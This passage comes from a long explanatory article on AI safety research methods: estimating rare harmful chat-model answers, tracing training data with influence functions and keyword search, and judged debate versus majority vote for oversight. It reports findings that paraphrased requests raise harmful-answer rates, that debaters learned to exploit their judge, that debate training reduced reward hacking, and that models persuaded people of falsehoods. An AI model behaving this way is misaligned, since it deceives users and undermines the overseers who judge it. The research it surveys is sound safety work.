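Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched a public contest to improve its methods for random networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC admitted that these methods break down as depth grows, but it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. The first main phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. Improved forms of sampling did best, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*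 (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries. One entrant found that the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32.

Another team cut the third-order method's error by 77% without using samples, but the error was still about eight times that of the team's own sampling method, which ran the network on carefully spaced inputs. The team did better by combining the two approaches, using a calculated estimate for a middle layer to correct the sampled answer, which reduced the error by 17.6%. The survey covers only entries whose designers described them, and many high-scoring entrants published nothing.

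The second phase should have suited ARC's approach better. It used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). ARC conjectures that its method's error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which was one-eighth of the ratio in the first phase.

### Importance sampling on chat models

Importance sampling already works on much larger, trained models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used it to estimate how often a chat model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They kept the request fixed and sampled the model's responses at random, as is usual for chat models, whereas Wu and Hilton varied the input and always took the model's top-scoring token.

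A single answer is a poor test of whether a model will respond harmfully to a request. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

To avoid taking so many samples, they drew answers from an altered version of the model that was more likely to comply, then weighted each harmful answer by p(x)/q(x), as before. Across tests of harmful answers, flattery and made-up facts, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

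The estimates were very sensitive to wording. For one request, Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of giving a harmful answer. The most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised this to 28%. A developer therefore needs estimates for many requests. If a fraction F of requests have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 0.99 and 100 requests, that is 63%. Angell and colleagues used this formula to predict the worst risks among held-out paraphrases, with good results.

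The lowest estimates are hard to verify. The researchers checked their method against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer, so the comparison can't confirm an estimate of one in eight million. The method can also miss a kind of harmful answer that the original model occasionally gives but the altered one almost never does. It relies on another language model to recognize harmful answers, so the estimate leaves out any that this model misses.

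## Influence functions and keyword search for tracing training data

If testers find that a model gives harmful answers, its developer may want to know which training examples are responsible. There may be very few of them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned a chat version of Llama 2 on 230 harmless examples and 20 harmful ones, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.24% to 90%. A developer who could identify the 20 harmful examples could delete them and retrain the model.

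Researchers usually say a training example contributed to a model's answer if a model trained on everything else would have been less likely to give that answer. Checking this directly requires retraining the model once for every example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. Functional attribution, the method for flagging anomalies, is a variant of them. The simple baseline is a keyword search of the training data.

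### The influence formula

Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimize the average loss over n examples. If one example z then counts slightly more than the others, by an amount ε, the best weights shift at a rate of

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on that example and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n. The loss on a query q, meaning a prompt together with an answer, therefore changes by about 1/n times

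influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive score means that removing the example would make the answer less likely.

The training gradient ∇L(z) describes how the training example z pushes on each weight. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the weights, which is small in directions where the average loss rises steeply and larger where it is nearly flat. The query gradient ∇L(q) then measures how much that change affects the answer.

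For example, a model might have two weights, a diagonal Hessian with entries 4 and 0.5, and a query gradient of (1, 1). Training example A has gradient (4, 0) and training example B has gradient (0, 1). Their scores would be 4 and 1 without the Hessian, but dividing by its entries changes them to 4/4 = 1 and 1/0.5 = 2, so B scores higher than A despite having a smaller gradient.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence*. Developers rarely train them to convergence, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, so H may have no usable inverse. Damping, which adds a small constant to H's diagonal, makes the calculation possible but changes what the score estimates.

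The formula also estimates the effect of removing only one example at a time. If a hundred passages state the same fact, removing any one of them may not affect the model, although removing all of them would keep it from learning the fact. Even retraining the model without an example gives a noisy measure of that example's effect, because the result depends heavily on randomness in training.

Size is another obstacle. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three ways of doing so:

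- GradSim leaves the Hessian out and compares the two gradients directly.
- TrackStar compresses the gradients and estimates the Hessian from how they vary together across examples.
- K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian by combining two much smaller matrices. EK-FAC is a refinement of this.

### Keyword search with BM25

BM25 is a formula from the 1990s for ranking search results. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, use a version that scores a document d for a query q by adding up, over all words w,

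q_w · IDF(w) · d_w / (d_w + k(1 − b + bℓ)).

Here q_w and d_w are the number of times the word appears in the query and the document, ℓ is the document's length divided by the average length, and k and b are constants. The rarity of the word is

IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n_w + 0.5)/(n_w + 0.5)),

where n_w of the N documents contain it. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in ten of them has a rarity of about 11.5, while a word found in half of them has 0.7. Repetition helps less and less. With k = 1 and a document of average length, the last factor is 0.5 for one occurrence, 0.67 for two and 0.91 for ten.

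BM25 keyword search doesn't use the model at all, so it returns the same list of documents for any two models that give the same answer to the same prompt, even if they learned the answer from different data. But it takes little enough compute to be used in OLMoTrace, a tool that traces a model's output through several trillion tokens of training data.

### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

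In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar and compared it with BM25 on an 8-billion-parameter model. They searched all of the model's training data, 365 million web passages containing 160 billion tokens. The queries were 5,415 facts phrased like "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA".

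They scored each method in two ways. The first was how high it ranked passages that another language model judged to state the fact. They divided one by the rank of the first such passage, which gives 1 for first place and 0.25 for fourth, and averaged the results over the queries.

The second test checked whether the passages affected the model's prediction. Retraining the model without each passage would have taken far too much compute, so Chang and colleagues instead trained the finished model for a single step on one retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over each method's top ten passages. They also ran both tests on a smaller collection of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, labeled with the facts they state.

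| Method | States the fact, web | Changes the prediction, web | States the fact, Wikipedia | Changes the prediction, Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83% | 0.592 | +0.41% |
| Text embeddings | 0.636 | +0.54% | 0.620 | +0.31% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% | 0.365 | +0.90% |

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding web passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages changed the prediction about two and a half times as much. Poor passages from BM25 don't explain the gap, because training on the Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's passages.

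TrackStar often retrieves passages that support an answer without stating it. For the claim that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu, an American professor. The model may have guessed the city from the name. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results were irrelevant, such as a podcast advertisement retrieved for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

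BM25 suits someone who wants to find where a claim appears in the training data, perhaps to correct it or credit the source, while TrackStar suits someone who wants to change what the model predicts. This difference may shrink as models improve, since Chang and colleagues found that the passages TrackStar retrieved stated the fact being traced more often as models grew and trained for longer.

The one-step test is limited because it measures the effect of training on a passage again, while the original question was how the model would differ if it had never been trained on that passage. If the model learned a fact early and thoroughly, the passages that taught it may have small gradients by the end of training and score low. The test also somewhat favours influence methods, because a training step follows the same gradients that these methods use to choose passages.

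That advantage didn't guarantee success. On the web data, a plain product of gradients reached only +0.04%. Scaling each gradient to length one, which stops long passages from dominating, raised this to +1.95%, and TrackStar's fuller approximation of the Hessian added the last 0.16. The Hessian mattered more on the Wikipedia sentences, where scaled gradients with no Hessian correction reached +0.65% and TrackStar reached +0.90%. Much of the improvement therefore came from a rescaling that isn't part of the original derivation.

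### Two tests that influence methods failed

Li and colleagues had reached a more negative conclusion. Their baseline was representation similarity, which compares the model's final-layer activations for the query with those for each training example. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on data containing several kinds of example, then checked how often each method's top-ranked training example was the same kind as the query.

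| Accuracy: best influence method / representation similarity | Llama 2 | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 7.3% / 97.7% | 21.2% / 96.0% |
| Same emotion | 33.2% / 88.5% | 43.8% / 92.2% |
| Same backdoor trigger, out of five | 42.6% / 100% | 20.0% / 95.7% |
| Same type of arithmetic problem | 99.0% / 100% | 96.0% / 100% |

These tests assume that the most influential examples are those most like the query, which favours a similarity measure. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. The models trained on the baseline's selections did better on two of the three datasets and about equally well on the third.

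They gave three reasons for the failure. First, damping can make the inverse Hessian almost proportional to the identity matrix, which reduces the compute-intensive methods to comparing gradients. Second, fine-tuning may not have converged. Third, a change in the weights may not indicate a change in behaviour, since harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights equally far but had very different effects on safety. The third reason is the weakest because it considers only the distance moved, while the influence formula also uses the direction. The formula they tested also didn't scale gradients to equal length, which might explain some of the difference from TrackStar's results.

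The second failure has a clearer explanation and a partial remedy. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each one. BM25 did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names. Representation similarity, which did best in Li and colleagues' tests, did badly throughout. Influence methods mostly failed, and the better ones got worse as more documents taught the same fact. TRAK, one of the better ones, recovered about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 did.

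Yu and colleagues traced the problem to individual tokens. The usual loss for a token with probability p is −ln p, and its gradient is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −ln(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the factor 1 − p is 0.01. The tokens the model has learned best, including those that express the fact, therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and hundreds of irrelevant tokens outweigh them.

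In one test with distracting documents, replacing the loss with the negative log-odds and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised a plain gradient product's recovery of correct documents from 1% to 100%. Averaged over all the settings, six methods gained between 35 and 72 percentage points from these changes.

The new loss also helped in a retraining test on another dataset. Retraining without the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest had lowered factual accuracy by 30%. With both changes, it lowered accuracy by 46%. The repaired method better estimates the effect of removing documents, but it follows the derivation of influence functions less closely, because that derivation requires the loss the model was trained on and the log-odds is a different loss.

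### Retraining without the evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test in which they could verify where a model had learned something. They trained one model on all the data and another on the same data minus every sentence they could find with a particular property. They kept the queries that only the first model got right, then checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

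In the linguistic setting, the property was one of four grammatical patterns. Each query was a pair such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, which largely cancels out what the two have in common. They also ranked them by the same difference in BM25 scores.

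The table gives the two models' accuracy and the share of each method's top ten sentences that had the property. Sindlinger and colleagues report some BM25 results only relative to the best influence method, which was K-FAC in all four cases.

| Pattern | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "himself", "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |
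| "not … anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | below K-FAC |
| "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | below K-FAC |
| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | level with K-FAC |

BM25's perfect score is weak evidence that it can trace causes. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the word "himself" or "herself", and the researchers had searched for such words to choose which sentences to remove, so BM25 was bound to find them. In the "anymore" pairs, the missing word is "not", which is much too common for a keyword search to find the right sentences.

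The low scores for influence functions are also hard to interpret. Many of the sentences that K-FAC chose for "The boy hurt himself" lacked a reflexive pronoun but had a related structure, like "The boy hurt his knee". These count as errors in the table, but a model could still learn from them. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) on 15 grammatical patterns. Removing such indirectly related influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

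The factual setting used claims such as "Paris is the capital of France". The removed sentences mentioned both the subject and the answer, or only one of them if it was fairly rare. Removing them lowered accuracy only slightly, from 20.5% to 17.3% for the model trained on Wikipedia and from 18.8% to 15.1% for the one trained on a broader collection. The full model knew only 261 facts that the filtered model didn't in the Wikipedia case, and only 52 in the broader case.

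On those facts, at most 26% of the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned both the subject and the answer, and at most 35% for the other model. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. BM25 scored lower, which seems to reverse Chang and colleagues' result, but the comparison method put it at a disadvantage. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the word "France", so BM25 returned any sentence about France. It improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, as anyone tracing a real answer would have to do.

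For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling gradients to length one, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. The same step had helped TrackStar a lot. The other single-name sentences may be real causes of the model's answers, since a model that has often read "Paris" is more likely to answer "Paris". The researchers didn't retrain the model without the sentences K-FAC selected, so they can't tell whether those sentences affected its answers.

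### How far the two rankings agree

Anders and colleagues found that keyword search and influence functions mostly choose different documents, which makes the distinction between them matter more. They ranked 100,000 training documents for each of 100 prompts, using BM25 for keyword search and EK-FAC for influence functions. For a model with a billion parameters, the two top-100 lists had 11% of their documents in common. This overlap is small but well above the 0.1% expected from unrelated rankings. When plain gradients replaced EK-FAC, the overlap with BM25 was 1%.

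The agreement is also uneven. EK-FAC's top 1,000 documents included 34% of BM25's top 100, while BM25's top 1,000 included 28% of EK-FAC's top 100. Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to find candidates and EK-FAC to rank them. This would save a lot of time, since EK-FAC took about an hour on 16 GPUs for each prompt. But a shortlist of BM25's top 1,000 documents would miss 72% of EK-FAC's top 100.

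In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) advise against substituting one kind of method for another. They compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models and tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another would rank higher. Between gradient methods and keyword methods, accuracy was at most about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also found that BM25 often matched documents because of repeated instructions and templates, which are common in assistant training data.

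### Behaviour without keywords

Safety researchers often want to trace a behaviour that no training example describes. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as harmful advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Its answers may share few words with the examples that caused them, so a keyword search would have little to match.

*Concept Influence* (2026) reports that removing the most influential examples reliably reduced this kind of misalignment, and that gradient-based methods did best when the training data differed greatly from the test questions. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that models became more misaligned when trained on examples with higher influence scores and less misaligned when trained on examples with lower ones. The most influential examples differed between models, so no ranking based on the text alone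 could have been right for all of them.

To understand why those examples mattered, the researchers rated each piece of advice for how wrong and how assertive it was. The ratings correlated somewhat with influence, but choosing training data by rating worked less well than choosing it by influence. The researchers found no convincing account of what the influential examples had in common.

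## Debate, majority vote and direct judging

Tracing a harmful answer to its training data starts with someone recognizing that the answer is harmful. Debate is a proposed way to evaluate answers that people can't judge reliably on their own, because the subject is too hard or the flaw too subtle.

"Debate" refers to two procedures. In a group discussion, usually called multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The most common final answer is the group's answer. In a judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed judged debate as a way to train systems more capable than the people supervising them.

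The simple baseline for a group discussion is a majority vote among models that answer independently. The baselines for judged debate are direct judging, in which the judge answers alone, and consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer.

### The argument for judged debate

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best strategy, and two copies of a model trained by debating each other should both learn to tell the truth.

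They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge whose running time can grow only as a fixed power of the question's length can solve fairly easy problems alone. If a powerful model supplies a solution, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are easy to check. If two powerful models argue in turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

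For example, suppose one debater claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. The judge asks for the count in each half of the range. The true counts are four and two, so the debater has to lie about at least one half, perhaps by claiming four and three. The opponent challenges the upper half, and the debater must split it again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. The opponent picks the range from 12 to 15, and two more rounds reduce the dispute to whether 15 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether 15 is prime. For the primes below a billion, the same procedure takes 30 rounds. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows more generally that if debate can decide a problem at all, the judge needs to check only about log *n* steps, where *n* is the length of the question.

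The argument assumes optimal play. The opponent has to know which half contains the lie, but for a large enough range, no real system could count the primes to find out, so a debater can lie safely. Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, and they leave the question of whether people are good enough judges to experiments.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time to a classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about what a pixel contained, so honesty was easier to enforce than in ordinary argument.

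### What a majority vote can and can't do

Suppose five models answer a yes-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The vote is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84.

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 70% to 84% without the models exchanging arguments. If the five models always gave the same answer, accuracy would stay at 70%.

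Real models fall somewhere in between. If one question in five contains a trap, and each model is right 10% of the time on those questions and 85% of the time on the rest, each model still averages 70%, but the majority vote is right 78% of the time. The vote is right on 97% of the ordinary questions but only 1% of the traps, which is worse than a single model. Adding voters would bring the total close to 80% but no higher, because the vote would be wrong on every trap.

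### Discussion against voting

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) examined how much of the benefit of multi-agent debate comes from the discussion itself. They ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, including tests of arithmetic, medicine and common sense, and varied which copies read each other's answers.

| Average accuracy | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
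| Best discussion (two rounds) | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Same discussion, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.5% |
| Majority vote, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote won using five answers per question, while a two-round discussion used fifteen. But Qwen's result depends heavily on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the discussion 76%. On the other six benchmarks, their average scores are nearly the same (73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for the discussion). With Llama, the vote still leads by about two points when arithmetic is left out. When the copies of Qwen played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, discussion beat the vote on medical questions by 84.2% to 82.4%.

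Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model of how beliefs change. Each participant has a weight for every possible answer, and adds one to an answer's weight each time any participant, including itself, gives that answer. Suppose a participant has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, which is a 60% belief in the right answer. It then reads five answers, counting its own, from participants with the same belief. On average three are right and two are wrong, so the weights become 9 and 6, which is still 60%. A particular discussion may raise or lower the belief, but the expected belief never changes.

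That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that participants count answers and ignore the reasons for them. Discussion is supposed to add reasons, so the proof can't show that discussion is useless. The better evidence is that the participants' average accuracy did stay nearly flat from round to round. Discussion that leaves average accuracy flat can even make the final vote less accurate. If it brought the five models in the earlier example into complete agreement without making any of them more accurate, the vote's accuracy would fall from 84% to 70%.

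Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that discussion lowered accuracy in many groups of models. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared the accuracy of each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of discussion. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten groups. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it fell in seven, and a group of one Llama and two Mistrals dropped from 40% to 28%. On school maths problems, six groups improved.

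Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to give up a right answer when nobody else in the group shared it. Telling them that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't help. The models were small or inexpensive even by 2025 standards, so the losses may not be the same size in current models.

### When discussion helps

An opposing theory, by Hu and colleagues (2025), treats discussion as a search for the right interpretation of a question. Each participant considers several interpretations and favours those that best explain what the others have written. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that, under this theory, discussion raises expected accuracy if at least one participant starts with a response that fits the true interpretation better than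 any other. Under further conditions, discussion is more accurate than majority vote. Yoa and colleagues consider the two theories compatible because Choi and colleagues assume that everyone's belief matches the average of the beliefs around them, and this assumption fails when a participant has a good argument.

The same theory also predicts how discussion goes wrong. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) points out that repeated or mutually consistent answers quickly dominate. If four participants give a wrong answer, and each answer is three times as likely under a mistaken interpretation as under the true one, together the answers favour the mistaken interpretation by 3⁴ = 81 to 1. A fifth participant's correct argument must outweigh those odds, even if the four erred for the same reason and so amount to one piece of evidence.

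Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, measured how often a correct minority prevails. With about the same amount of computation for each method, discussion averaged 74.8% on Qwen3 4B, against 71.6% for voting, and 60.1% on OLMo 3 7B, against 58.2%. Without 60 questions about morality, the lead on Qwen shrinks to 0.8 points. *MADIAVE* (2025), a study of product descriptions, found a similarly small advantage for discussion, 87.9% against 86.7%, with ten model calls per method.

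One test by Zhao and colleagues used four slightly altered copies of Qwen. At least one copy started with the right answer on 84.0% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 72.3%. Discussion followed by a final judging step reached 76.3%, closing about a third of that gap. By the last round, no copy gave the right answer on the remaining 23.7%, and many copies that had started in a correct minority had switched to a wrong answer.

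They also tested whether reasons affect a model apart from how many times each answer appears. They removed every stated answer from a correct argument and from an equally long wrong one, then showed each to a model. The correct argument left the model more favourable to the right answer, in both models and on both datasets, so the models were not just counting answers. According to *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), training models to debate can strengthen this effect, because their private criticisms of what they read come to favour the truth.

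### Judged debate up to 2024

Early experiments on judged debate mostly hid information from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate the answer to a question about a long story. The judge couldn't read the story but could see short quotations that a tool had verified. Debate produced more accurate judgments than consultancy, and more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. In a few tests without hidden information, where the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate did no better than direct judging.

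*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It beat direct judging when the judge couldn't see the source text, though letting the judge read the text worked better. On tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over direct judging.

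Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the experimenters assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%. If the adviser chose its own answer and was right 90% of the time, the same judge would score 90%. Direct judging is the more important comparison for deciding whether to use debate at all.

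Consultancy still shows how a judge who depends on one source can be misled. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models persuaded unsure people of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Nobody was refuting the models, so this doesn't contradict the claim about lying and refuting, but it suggests that people can't rely on lies sounding less convincing. When Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose its answer, the judge was equally convinced by right and wrong choices. With an opponent present, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often.

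### One critique does most of the work

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested debate against a stronger baseline. In debate, a strong model wrote a solution to a problem and argued for it, and the same model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was correct. A developer could use that label as a training reward. In consultancy, the judge heard the strong model without a critic, so the model never had to defend an answer it hadn't chosen.

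The table gives debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1, which is the average of the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
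| Programming | gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | −0.2 |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the unassisted judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections independently. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when there was a critic. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the gpt-oss judge verified the solution in 67–82% under consultancy but only 16–31% under debate. Because there were only five pairs, they regard this explanation as a well-supported hypothesis.

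Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single critique accounted for nearly all the gain. The result is therefore evidence for giving the judge an independent critic, but it provides little evidence about the longer exchange that the complexity argument depends on.

An even simpler procedure, using the critic's verdicts directly, might have worked almost as well. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. Keeping a judge makes sense if the critic might be dishonest, but Elasky and colleagues didn't test dishonest critics.

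### Letting the advisers agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) replaced competitive debate with cooperation. Two strong models that disagree look for the source of their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. A weak judge then reads the exchange and decides. The test used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at the start.

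| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Two separate advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Collaborative resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Always trusting the better adviser | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Averaged over both pairs, collaboration scored 62.1% and debate 49.2%. Debate scored well above the unaided judge's 19.6%, but one of the two advisers was always right, so picking one at random would score 50%. The judge scored 57.0% after reading two separate sets of arguments, with no interaction.

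Collaboration beat the better adviser with one pair of models and lost to it with the other. Identifying the better adviser would require labelled questions, though probably not many. The judge contributed little to collaboration, since it accepted the advisers' agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. The procedure is therefore close to a discussion between the two advisers, and it depends on their honesty. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably.

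Collaboration's advantage over debate was also limited to weak judges. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, collaboration scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judges but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower with the two stronger groups.

### People correct themselves more than models do

Most of these experiments used models as judges, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for the experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October. The questions concerned unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser. About half the participants in each experiment started with a false general belief about the topic.

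| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate significantly improved people's accuracy, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Before debate, however, people scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and more than half of their improvement only brought them up to that level. Among the models in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant.

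The models started with far more right answers than the people, so they had fewer wrong answers to correct. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed half of the model judges to hold a false belief about the topic and the other half a true one. From a starting accuracy of about 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points and GPT-4o gained seven, while the other three large models changed by less than two. These results are hard to interpret, because a model that keeps its assigned belief may just be following its instructions.

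None of these debaters had trained for debate, although the original argument is about what training would produce. Kenton and colleagues note that the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters that have finished training against the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two studies that did train models with debate. In one, from 2026, the training reduced reward hacking, where models exploit flaws in their reward. In the other, debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

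### When most voters share a mistake

A majority vote can't replace debate when most voters make the same mistake, because the vote returns that mistake, and adding voters makes this outcome more certain. In a debate, someone has the chance to give a reason why the answer is wrong.

Experiments have only partly tested whether debate helps when the majority starts out wrong. Zhao and colleagues showed that discussion among models sometimes leads the group to adopt a correct minority's answer, but often doesn't. Carro and colleagues come closest to testing this with judged debate. The majority vote of their human participants was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards, though these figures include groups whose majority was right from the start. Letting people discuss the question after the debate didn't help (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

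They also built panels of model judges in which most members held the false belief. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it in 17.7%. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where lone judges gave up right answers in 18.7% of cases and corrected wrong ones in 25.8%. This reversal was statistically clear only in panels of seven, where discussion among different models also raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

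None of these studies compares a vote among strong models with a judged debate on questions that most of the strong models get wrong. Jiang and colleagues excluded every question that both advisers initially answered wrong. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with the solution, and most of its errors were endorsements of wrong solutions, so a mistake shared by both models could go unchallenged in the debate. Assigning one debater to the opposing side prevents this, but only if the right answer is already among the options.

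## Why the simple baselines won, and where the cases differ

The designers of debate, like those of the other methods in the table below, had a good argument for their method, but a simpler baseline then did about as well or better. The methods lost in very different ways, and the later results also differ a lot.

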